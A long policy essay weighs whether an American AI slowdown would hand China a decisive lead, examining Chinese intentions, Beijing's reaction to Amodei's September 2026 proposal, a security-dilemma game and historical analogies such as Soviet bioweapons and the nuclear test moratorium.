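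Ó hÉigeartaigh is also the best-known critic of the claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and means to turn it into lasting dominance, which he attacks in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote his conclusion that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". With Loke, he writes that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close and thought current methods would probably not be enough to reach it. They think the race to AGI is among American companies.

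Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that winning such a race could matter. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying it is plausible that AI will one day let whoever is ahead keep and extend the advantage indefinitely. He disputes that Beijing is pursuing this. If Beijing came to share his view of what AI might do, it would have a reason to start pursuing it.

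### What the founders say

Several leaders of Chinese AI companies describe their goals much as their American counterparts do. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years", and Tang Jie, who founded the company now known as Z.ai, spoke of researching superintelligence and aiming to lead the world. Others disagree, including Baidu's Robin Li, who said that the most powerful AI at the time was far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there.

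Few of these statements are about national power. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, gave a financial reason for his company's goal, saying that wages make up half of the world's economic output, so AI that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry. Ambitious talk also helps companies recruit and raise funds. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that makes fun of the hype by advertising itself as "all about bubbles". She suggests asking anyone who claims that China is serious about AGI what they mean by "AGI" and who they mean by "China".

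ChinaTalk decided that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy, and described China as a patchwork of founders who dream of AGI, officials who want practical results and investors who waver. This description is fair, but it doesn't rule out a Chinese lead. Private companies, not a government project, took the United States to the frontier. If American laboratories stopped for two years while DeepSeek and Moonshot carried on, a Chinese company could take the lead even if the Chinese government had never decided that it should.

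Money and chips would limit how fast they could do it. In the period ChinaTalk covers, Liang complained that Chinese investors wanted quick returns, and Moonshot had received about $1 billion from Alibaba at a time when Microsoft had put $14 billion into OpenAI. Some investors changed their minds after DeepSeek's success. One who had called believers in AGI "delusional" said a year later that DeepSeek was almost making him a believer. An American slowdown might win over more investors, because a Chinese company would then have a realistic chance of coming first.

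### Whether Beijing would misuse a lead

The argument that China would use more powerful AI for repression and military advantage rests mostly on what the Chinese state already does with AI. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic cites the facial recognition and biometric records that security agencies use against ethnic minorities in Xinjiang, the censorship of speech, and the hacking of foreign companies and governments. Chinese military strategists see AI as the way to catch up with American forces and eventually surpass them. The army already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks.

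The repression in Xinjiang is appalling, but it bears less on the premise than some of the other examples because it did not depend on a lead over the United States. Anthropic replies that better AI would remove one of the historical limits on authoritarian rule, the need for many people willing to enforce it, and that Beijing exports its surveillance technology to other autocrats. That is a reason to worry about how good Chinese models become, more than about whether they are ahead.

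Hacking is different because being first gives an immediate advantage. Anthropic's Mythos Preview can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack by itself. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Chinese intelligence agencies could have used it against American infrastructure before defenders had anything similar. It would be naive to expect restraint given what Chinese hackers have done with weaker tools, so the evidence for misuse is strong on this narrow point.

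There is less evidence for the larger claim that China would use a lead to dominate other countries. Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, Washington has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and curbed distillation. American models are one to two years ahead, and democracies use the time to set the rules for AI. In the second, Washington has done neither. Chinese models are still a few months behind, but China has adopted them faster in its economy and army, its hackers have got into more of the world's critical infrastructure, and cheap data centers built by Huawei and Alibaba give it influence over poorer countries.

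In the scenario Anthropic warns about, China mostly remains slightly behind. Anthropic even says that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. The harm comes from the spread of AI through the Chinese economy, commercial success abroad and ordinary espionage, without any bid for superintelligence. This makes the threat more believable, because Beijing is already doing everything it requires, but it also weakens the link to American restrictions. If China can do most of this damage from a few months behind, keeping American laboratories at full speed will not prevent it. The measures that might are the ones Anthropic recommends, which mainly limit what China can get.

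Panickssery's *China Derangement Syndrome* separates three things that people might mean by losing to China. China could conquer or control the United States. It could become richer and more admired, so that other countries copied its system of government. Or it could make its own government so secure that the United States could never overthrow it. The third would harm Americans only if they had planned an overthrow, though it could be very bad for Chinese citizens. Preventing conquest would justify large risks, but little in what Beijing says or funds suggests that conquest is its goal. A critic could fairly answer that governments seldom announce such goals, and that a country's aims tend to grow with its power.

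### Reading intentions

Outsiders have to infer Beijing's aims from ambiguous official texts. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes one that encourages developers to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The text uses the same Chinese term that the Politburo used in 2023, so a reader could take it as a change of policy or a continuation. Officials also choose their words for an audience. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China would not engage in "unrestrained international competition". The Skeptic took this as a sign of caution, while the Believer took it as diplomatic talk to avoid frightening Washington.

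Most of the evidence is also getting old. ChinaTalk warned that its debate was a snapshot of early 2025. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in September 2025, seven months before Mythos Preview. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still found that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", but they limited this finding to its public statements and actions. Several of the sources they cite date from 2025. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Qian quotes, said in December 2025 that he was thankful China did not seem to take AGI very seriously. He added that dangerous things could happen if it began to, because a latecomer has to pay more to catch up.

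ChinaTalk suggested that if a change came, the government or large investors would start to concentrate resources drastically and change their tone in public. This is a useful test because chips are scarce in China, and a project that needed hundreds of thousands of them in a few places would be hard to hide completely. By late 2026, the tone had changed more visibly than the concentration of resources.

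An American slowdown could itself change what Beijing wants. Any Chinese advisers who doubt that AGI is near would have good reason to reconsider if the United States held back its most valuable industry because it feared AGI. They might conclude that the technology is too dangerous to rush, or that it is worth far more than they had thought. Nobody knows which conclusion they would reach, and evidence about China's aims while America is racing is not enough to predict it.

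### How Beijing took the proposals of September 2026

The Chinese government's reaction to Amodei's essay is a small clue to what it wants. On 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for "open and inclusive" development. Forbes BiH's *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja* noted that he did not directly address slowing down.

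The state-run Global Times was blunter. Its editorial, which called the essay a "Cold War playbook", accused Amodei of wanting to choke China's development to widen the gap before negotiating a slowdown. ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) lists the three measures it opposed: bans on selling China powerful chips and chipmaking machines, action against distillation, and tighter security to prevent theft of model weights (the internal numbers that store what a model has learned). NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reported that the editorial also argued that shutting China out would increase the "risks of loss of control".

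The charge of containment is partly right. Amodei does want to keep China behind while American laboratories slow down, and his plan depends on it. But he said so openly, and he also proposed coordinating with Beijing as far as possible. The Global Times objected more to China being held back than to the idea of going slower, as one would expect if independence is the main motive. The episode can't show how Beijing would respond to a slowdown without the chip controls, because Amodei proposed the two together.

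Two days later, in the same newspaper, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who saw no real difference between Amodei and the officials who had dismissed him. They said both wanted to preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Ma's claim about the American companies is premise 3 with the countries reversed, since Americans who oppose a slowdown say that China would never hold back.

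### The Chinese version of the argument

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was the most senior Chinese official to set out this kind of reasoning that month, in an article published the same weekend as Amodei's essay. He called AI a new arena of strategic rivalry among the major powers. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports that he warned that countries with an advantage in AI might invoke national security to restrict technology, monopolize standards and close off their systems. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) adds that he accused "certain nations", meaning the United States, of already using their lead to hinder innovation elsewhere.

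The security fears of China's intelligence chief closely resemble those Anthropic expresses about China. He named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of new threats, and warned of large-scale espionage and attacks on Chinese infrastructure, according to Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026). Vanguardia's *El jefe de los servicios de inteligencia chinos advierte que la IA* reports that he wrote that the side with algorithms more accurate in perception, judgment and strikes will take the initiative in war. He also thought China risked losing the technological race with the United States unless it kept advancing safely, according to the same article.

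Chen cites the rivalry as a reason for more party control and stricter government supervision, whereas Trump and Johnson cite it as a reason to avoid regulating AI. He wants innovation to be the driving force and security the minimum requirement. Much of that control is meant to keep the Communist Party in power, and he says far more about deepfakes and hostile propaganda than about AI systems escaping their makers. Still, a government can evidently believe both that it is in a strategic contest and that it needs oversight.

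Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, told Infobae that China was approaching its AI safety talks with Washington as a rival and would never give up its political security for an international agreement.

### How fear could create the motive

Each government has officials who believe that the other would use a lead in AI against them. This can create a security dilemma, in which steps each country takes to protect itself push both into a race that neither wanted. Washington restricts chip exports and speeds up its laboratories to protect itself. Beijing cannot tell whether Washington wants protection or the power to overthrow it, so it speeds up its own AI development, which Washington takes as proof of what it feared.

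Some American writing gives Beijing grounds for the darker reading. Amadori and colleagues quote an essay Amodei published before he called for a slowdown, in which he hoped that democracies could turn superiority in AI into a lasting advantage and perhaps an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. They also quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who proposed offering China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win decisively. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to reach AGI, like the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs.

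A simple game shows how fear can do the work of ambition. Suppose China's government values the four possible outcomes as follows:

| | The United States holds back | The United States races |
|---|---|---|
| China holds back | 4 | 0 |
| China races | 3 | 2 |

This government would rather both countries held back than win a race, but its worst outcome is to hold back alone. If *p* is the probability it gives to American restraint, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, so it holds back only if *p* is more than two-thirds. At 80 per cent, it holds back (3.2 against 2.8). If speeches in Washington about winning reduce *p* to 50 per cent, it races (2.5 against 2), even though its preferences have not changed.

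A government seeking dominance would value racing alone at more than 4, say 5, and with the other values unchanged it would race whatever it thought the Americans would do. While racing, the frightened government and the ambitious one would look the same from Washington, but only the frightened one would stop if it believed that an American slowdown was real.

AI makes this worse than older arms races in some respects. Rendall and colleagues note that AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles, so each side can easily overestimate the other. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the beliefs that might lead the United States to race also make a race very dangerous. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, a rival that is about to lose the race has a strong reason to start a conflict before that happens. On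 those assumptions, China could behave like an enemy even if it did not want to dominate anyone.

American conduct can explain only some of China's behavior. China set up its first large semiconductor fund in 2014, and Anthropic points out that Beijing's drive for its own chip industry began years before the export controls. American officials and companies have also been talking about a race since 2017, yet nine years later Rendall and colleagues still do not find China racing to superintelligence. Either American conduct has only a weak effect on China, or Beijing has not yet believed that superintelligence is close enough to fear. The second explanation is more worrying, because events in 2026 gave Beijing many more reasons to believe it is that close.

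Rendall and colleagues suggest reducing the fear, without giving up much of a lead, by sharing research on keeping AI under control. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorization, because it did not want the Soviets to lose control of their weapons. The comparison is not exact, because some safety research would also make Chinese models more useful. But both a frightened government and an ambitious one would have reason to accept the offer, since neither gains anything from AI it cannot control.

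## Past cases in which one country held back

The US government has had to guess at a hostile government's intentions before, and archives now show how accurate some of those guesses were. Five cases help to test premises 2 to 4 (that the lead is small enough to lose, that the rival does not slow in turn, and that it would use the lead to harm others). In two of them, the United States stopped work on weapons that the Soviet Union could also build. Two others were races rather than cases of restraint, and in both the enemy turned out to be behind. The fifth is a limit on funding for medical research, which is useful mainly because economists measured the losses it caused.

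### Biological weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States stopped all offensive work, kept a defensive research programme and destroyed its stockpile over the next few years.

This was a small sacrifice, because few officials thought the weapons were worth having. In a summary that October, National Security Council staff called them unreliable, hard to control and probably redundant in a nuclear war. Every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed keeping a full capability. The staff knew very little about what other countries were doing, and described the threat as "unclear, undefined and undetectable".

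Britain had meanwhile proposed a treaty. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the draft banned research and provided for on-site inspection, but the Americans and Soviets removed both provisions. The Biological Weapons Convention, which governments signed in April 1972, gave them no means of checking on each other.

A few months before signing the ban, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme. It grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, including factories that could start producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. Western governments did not learn its full extent until senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied to American and British leaders that the programme existed, though Politburo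 papers show that he knew about it. This is about as strong a historical case as there is for premise 3, because the rival signed a ban, broke it for nearly two decades and hid most of what it was doing.

The reasons for the expansion support the argument less. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) draws on interviews with scientists who worked in the programme. One recalled that it had achieved so little by the late 1960s that commanders considered closing it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the Politburo, and General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the programme, rescued it. Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetic engineering and reportedly said that the party would pay for one weapon but not for ten medicines. Smirnov needed a reason to keep the programme. Both could argue that the Americans were secretly working on the same thing,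 and the KGB told the scientists so.

American agencies helped to make that believable. The FBI and the army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information since 1965. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to suggest that a secret American weapons programme was continuing. The National Security Council found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas calling the deception "a horrendous mistake". The CIA also kept a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in breach of Nixon's order. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, thinks such revelations probably helped to motivate the Soviet programme. But a Senate committee exposed the stock only in 1975, so that revelation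 cannot explain a decision made by 1971. The effect of the false messages is also uncertain, because the Central Committee papers that researchers have obtained never mention them, though the earliest date from 1986.

Many of the people involved in the Soviet biological weapons programme doubted that the Americans had stopped theirs, so Moscow does not seem to have expanded the programme to take advantage of an American halt. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured the former weapons buildings in Maryland and complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision to end the American programme may have encouraged the Soviet officials who thought the weapons were useless. More convincing proof of the halt might have helped them win the argument, but the records that could settle this are still secret.

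The Soviets could still draw on American ideas after the United States ended its biological weapons programme. Leitenberg notes that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something visible in American work before 1969, and that the Pentagon had carelessly published technical details of its bomblets. The new element was molecular genetics, which came from open civilian science that Nixon's decision did not restrict.

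The Soviet Union gained very little power from its biological weapons programme. By 1990 it had tested 13 agents with their delivery systems, but its stockpile still consisted of ordinary strains, not engineered ones. Its bombers could not deliver them to the continental United States, except Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe. Several of the programme's scientists thought the weapons were meant for China. Moscow also could not threaten anyone with weapons it denied having. The programme most clearly harmed Soviet citizens, dozens of whom died after anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979.

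The programme could have killed enormous numbers of people in a major war, and the world was lucky that no such war came. The United States had kept its nuclear weapons, so it could still retaliate after giving up biological ones. The case shows that a rival can cheat on a large scale without gaining dominance, at least when the leading country gives up something of little military value and keeps something much stronger.

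### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States and the Soviet Union both stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the moratorium to public fear of radioactive fallout. The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it was halting its tests. In August, President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from the end of October, when talks on a permanent ban would begin. Both countries rushed through a last series of tests that autumn before stopping.

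The two sides had no treaty and no inspectors. Their experts had agreed in the summer of 1958 that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But the governments never built the network because they could not agree on who would staff the posts or how often inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor. For years the Americans wanted about 20 visits a year and the Soviets usually offered three. American officials worried that the Soviets were testing in secret, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, but as far as anyone has been able to establish, they were not.

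At the end of August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It had prepared in secret for months while its diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva, and it then carried out 45 tests in 65 days, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The White House (1961) called the announcement "atomic blackmail". Within days, Kennedy ordered underground tests, which began in mid-September, but the United States did not resume testing in the atmosphere until the following April.

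The Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group, a group of American weapons physicists under Hans Bethe, studied the Soviet tests that winter and found "a highly sophisticated nuclear weapons technology". Twelve of the explosions were between 1.5 and 5 megatons, which suggested work on missile warheads. Some American scientists thought the Soviets had caught up in weapon design. But Kennedy (1962), in *1962 presidential speech president kennedy on disarmament and testing*, told the public that the tests had not by themselves given the Soviet Union superiority. After a second Soviet series, the NSAM 205 Committee, which assessed Soviet testing for the White House, concluded in February 1963 that the advances in weapons below a megaton had no major military significance.

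Both sides of the AI debate can cite the nuclear test moratorium. Defenders of the rival-advantage argument can point out that the Soviet government prepared in secret and chose when to resume testing, while the United States took almost eight months to fully resume its own. In response, Kennedy said he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. Critics of the argument can reply that a hostile government stopped testing for 34 months with nothing to enforce its promise. They can add that some Americans also wanted to resume. The Pentagon and the American weapons laboratories pressed for more tests throughout the moratorium, and Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States no longer considered itself bound by it.

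A halt that both sides keep does not change the lead, but the lead can shrink when the halt ends. If the leading country needs eight months to restart and its rival is ready immediately, the leader can lose up to eight months of its lead. A country can reduce that risk by staying ready to resume, which is difficult when resuming requires ships, aircraft and a test site in the Pacific. Staying ready would presumably be easier for an AI laboratory that had kept its staff and chips.

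The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 was more durable. It banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each side could detect the other's explosions from a distance, but allowed underground tests, where it often could not. The arms race therefore continued underground. France and China did not sign, and went on testing in the atmosphere for years. It is unclear whether compliance with an AI agreement could be checked as easily.

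### The missile gap

The Soviet refusal to admit inspectors looked to many Americans like preparation for cheating. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs, which Burr and Montford quote, that the Soviets refused because inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

He had good reason to hide that weakness, because much of the American public believed the opposite. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, American intelligence forecast that the Soviets could have up to 500 intercontinental missiles within about four years, far more than the United States planned to have by then. Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

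Satellite photographs gradually made clear that the missile gap did not exist. In September 1961 the US intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and the true number was probably four. The United States was ahead, but the new administration had already decided to build more missiles, and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union expanded its own force in the 1960s and by about 1970 had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The false belief in a Soviet lead had helped to bring this competition forward, though the American build-up was not the only cause of the Soviet expansion. Soviet leaders had also had to back down over Cuba in 1962.

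This case bears on premise 2 because it shows how wrong a government can be about who is ahead when it cannot see the other side's weapons and the people making the estimates want bigger budgets. It is not evidence about what happens to a country that holds back, since nobody was proposing to do so. Soviet officials also misjudged their rival's strength. Zilinskas reports that military intelligence often gave the General Staff vastly exaggerated figures for American forces, which helped generals get money for the weapons they wanted.

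The missile gap is only partly comparable to AI. Anyone can run the models that Chinese companies have released, so today's estimates of the gap differ by months, whereas the missile forecasts were wrong by a factor of about a hundred. A claim that China has a secret project far ahead of its released models would be much more like the missile gap, because outsiders could not test it and China's silence would neither confirm nor refute it.

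### The German atomic bomb

The Allies had good reason to fear a German atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the mines it controlled. The United States eventually spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project.

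In 1942 German authorities concluded that an atomic bomb would take too long to affect the war, and left the physicists with modest funds to work on a reactor. The Allies did not know this. In November 1944 Alsos, an American scientific intelligence mission that had followed the armies into France, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one.

Germany scaled down its nuclear project for its own reasons, without knowing how fast the Americans were moving. This counts against the assumption that a ruthless rival will pursue a technology just because it is powerful. Nazi Germany was as willing to harm others as any government has ever been, as premise 4 assumes of a rival, yet it spent its money on other things.

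The Allies were right to start work on an atomic bomb, because nobody in 1941 could rule out a German one, and even a small chance of Hitler having the only bomb justified an enormous effort. The case supports a version of the rival-advantage argument that rests on the stakes and does not require knowing what the rival is doing.

Almost everyone kept working on the project after the evidence from Strasbourg removed the original reason for it. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at Los Alamos, left at the end of 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up, and he was the only scientist to resign on those grounds. In August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered, the United States dropped two bombs on Japan. By then there were other arguments for continuing, including the war in the Pacific and rivalry with the Soviet Union. But a government that justifies a race by what its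 rival is doing should be able to say what evidence would end the race, and in this case nobody had. Soviet spies inside the project also passed on its designs, so some of the work the Allies did to stay ahead of Germany went to the Soviet Union. The four years in which only the United States had the bomb are evidence about premise 5 (that a lead gives power over other states).

### Stem cells after 2001

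On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Only research on cell lines that already existed could receive federal money. Scientists could still create new lines with private or state money, but many of them warned that the United States would fall behind.

*Growing Stem Cells* (2012), by the economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern, measured the policy's effects. Researchers usually cite the discoveries they build on, so the economists counted later papers that cited the field's most important early ones, and separated those by American scientists from those by scientists elsewhere. They then compared the change after 2001 with the change in research that the policy did not affect. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that would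 have affected American and foreign scientists alike, such as growing excitement about the field.

American output fell 35 to 40 per cent short of what economists would otherwise have expected. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and it then shrank. The recovery came mainly from researchers at elite universities, who could more easily find other money, and from Americans who worked with foreign partners. If the shortfall had lasted exactly two years, the United States would have lost about eight to ten months of research output in this field.

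That loss is substantial for a rule that banned nothing, and it fits the evidence from European data protection law that restricting an input does more damage than adding paperwork. As with the European venture capital figures, the estimate could be too high, because any scientists or funders who moved abroad raised foreign output as well as lowering American output. The study also counts papers, and a country can publish fewer of them and still make the important discoveries.

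In 2004 and 2005 a South Korean team led by Hwang Woo-suk reported that it had cloned human embryos and obtained stem cells from them. Critics of the Bush policy, who feared that other countries would pull ahead, cited this as a sign of American decline. Hwang had fabricated the results, and the journal *Science* retracted both papers in January 2006. The real breakthrough came from Japan later that year, when Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi turned ordinary mouse cells into something very like embryonic stem cells without using embryos. Japan's own rules on embryo research were strict, so loose regulation does not explain its success. In 2007 a team in Kyoto and another in Wisconsin published the same result with human cells almost simultaneously.

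This case provides very little evidence on premises 3 and 4, because the competitors were mostly friendly countries that published their findings. It provides better evidence on premise 1 (that the restriction slows development substantially). The restriction's effect faded because American scientists found other sources of money, including $3 billion in bonds that Californian voters approved in 2004. A legal cap on the compute that any developer may use could not be avoided this way, so its effects might last much longer.

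### Which way the cases point

| Case | What the United States did | Could it check on the rival? | What the rival did | Bearing on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Stopped alone, then signed a ban | No | Expanded in secret, without gaining dominance | Supports premise 3 but not the feared result |
| Nuclear tests | Stopped alongside the rival | Partly | Stopped for 34 months, then resumed first | Cuts both ways |
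| Missile gap | Built more missiles | Not until satellites | Was far behind | Against premise 2 as people stated it then |
| German bomb | Raced | Not until late 1944 | Had scaled down in 1942 | Supports starting a race, not continuing it |
| Stem cells | Limited federal funding | Yes, research was public | Friendly countries continued | Supports premise 1 for a few years |

American intelligence misjudged the rival in three of these cases. It overestimated Soviet missiles and German physics, and underestimated the size of the Soviet germ programme. A government that assumed the worst each time would have been right once, while one that assumed the best would have been right twice but would have missed an illegal weapons programme employing thousands of people. In each case, better information would have been more useful than another year of rapid development.

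The cases also show that a rival can carry on without gaining power from it, although the rival-advantage argument usually assumes both will happen. The Soviet Union carried on with biological weapons and resumed nuclear testing before the United States did, but neither decision gave it power over the United States. However, in both cases the United States kept or quickly restored a nuclear force that could destroy the Soviet Union. A country that paused AI would have no obvious equivalent if AI itself became the decisive weapon.

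### How far the analogies go

Only two of the five cases involve a country holding back from something that a hostile state could also do. Even if both count as examples of a rival that would not hold back, two cases are weak evidence. If rivals carried on only half the time, both cases would still turn out that way a quarter of the time.

The choice of cases also strongly influences the answer. A defender of the argument could choose the 1930s, when Britain was slow to rearm while Germany broke the limits on its forces and went on to conquer most of Europe. A critic could choose supersonic airliners. Congress stopped paying for an American one in 1971, amid warnings about foreign competition, while Britain and France went ahead with Concorde and the Soviet Union with the Tu-144. Concorde lost its governments a great deal of money, and the Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year. Neither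 example shows whether restricting AI is more like delaying rearmament or cancelling an airliner. Cases in which a country held back and nothing happened are probably missing, because few people write histories of them.

AI also spreads differently from the technologies in these cases. The Soviet Union needed dozens of facilities and many years to turn published biology into weapons, and even with a stolen bomb design, it still had to produce the plutonium. Someone who steals an AI model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. That makes a lead in AI harder to keep than a lead in bombs. But Chinese developers also learn from each new American model, so an American pause would slow them in a way that Nixon's decision did not slow Soviet biologists.

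Governments owned the weapons programmes and could end them by order. Private companies build frontier models and sell them to hundreds of millions of people, so a halt would mean giving up far more than Nixon did when he renounced biological weapons, which most of his advisers thought were useless. A government is therefore less likely to order a halt, and its rival has more reason to doubt that the halt is real. Soviet officials toured the emptied laboratories and still were not convinced. A Chinese official would find it even harder to confirm that an American company had stopped training a model, because the same chips could be running models for customers.

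## Whether a lead in AI gives a state power over others

Premise 5 is that a lead in AI would let a state make other states do what it wanted, unlike the Soviet Union's secret germ factories, which gave it no hold over the United States. Few politicians explain how a lead in AI would do this. Bauschard quotes Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead would put Beijing in a position to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. He calls the reasoning an "incomplete link chain", a term from competitive debating. He lists a dozen areas in which a country could lead, from cyber defense to technical education, and points out that the same country need not lead in all of them.

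Three kinds of lead matter most for this premise. A country leads in model capability if its best models can do more than other countries' models, which the benchmark comparisons measure. It leads in use if its companies, agencies and armed forces have put more AI to work. It has a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized in 2014, if it could dominate every rival. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* uses a more practical test for China, counting it as "near-totally disempowered" if the Communist Party had lost power or the country was no longer a great power.

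### From a better model to a threat

Suppose a Chinese laboratory builds a model that is better than any American one at controlling swarms of drones. Before Beijing can coerce anyone with it, the model has to work as well in bad weather and under jamming as it did in tests. The army has to obtain it and trust it. Factories have to build the drones, which takes minerals, motors and trained engineers, and military units have to learn to fight with the drones. All this has to happen before the other side finds a counter. Even then, the better weapon gives Beijing power over another government only if that government would rather give in than fight.

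In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the Stanford political scientist James Fearon examines the steps between a lead in AI and power over other states. Even a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, he argues, still has to be manufactured and depends on "a thousand tiny policy decisions" made by people who want different things and do not share all they know. He doubts that even a very clever AI can remove those conflicts.

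A lead in models can therefore grow or shrink on its way to the battlefield:

lead in fielded weapons = *L* + (rival's time to field) − (leader's time to field)

If one state is seven months ahead of its rival in AI models and both armies need two years to turn a model into a working weapon, the leading state fields the weapon seven months earlier. If the rival needs only 15 months and the leader still needs two years, the rival fields the weapon two months before the leader.

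Cyberattacks require the fewest steps to turn a lead in AI into power over other states, because software needs no factories and the targets are already connected. A lead of a few months could therefore matter a great deal. But a state can use secret access to a network more easily for spying or damage than for coercion, since a government that receives a specific threat can look for the hole and close it. Fearon also expects cyberattacks to make all armies less sure that their own systems will work, which could discourage them from attacking. He makes an exception for a state whose AI could find every intruder in its own networks while disabling the enemy's. This ability would greatly strengthen the state's conventional forces, at least for a while.

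Most technologies have not given their inventors much power over anyone. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an Astral Codex Ten essay from before GPT-5, Scott Alexander gives electricity and cars as examples. Edison and Ford got rich, but the balance of power hardly changed, and every developed country now has both technologies. Alexander thinks people remember the race for nuclear weapons because a country either has them or does not. He considers stealth bombers more typical, since a country without them still has planes that are only slightly worse. He expects AI to resemble the stealth bomber unless it improves itself extremely fast.

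### Use and computing power

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that spreading a technology matters more to a country's power than inventing it. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he finds that in past industrial revolutions, general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers made a country more powerful only once they had spread through many industries. This spread took decades and depended more on a large supply of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant ones. In the late nineteenth century, Germany was ahead of the United States in much of science, but American industry spread machine tools and interchangeable parts more widely, and the United States became the leading industrial power. In the 1980s, many Americans feared Japan's strength in semiconductors and consumer electronics. American businesses then adopted computers more widely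 than Japanese businesses did, and Japan did not overtake the United States.

If AI follows this pattern, a few months at the frontier will make little difference to national power. Delaying the next model would do the country little harm, but a rule that kept hospitals and manufacturers from using existing models could do a lot. China's AI Plus programme, which is mostly about adoption, would deserve more attention in Washington than Kimi K3. The pattern might not hold, though, because diffusion was slow partly while people redesigned factories and retrained workers, and AI that can do an engineer's job could speed up that work. Ding's cases are also about economic strength that countries built over generations, so they are weak evidence about a sudden military advantage.

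Heim reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the supply of chips. In April 2025 he predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but argued that this would not be decisive. He compares AI systems to "virtual employees", whose number depends on how much compute a country has. He estimated that the United States had about ten times as much compute as China, so with equally good models it could put ten times as many virtual employees to work on drug discovery, logistics or AI research, and the gains would compound.

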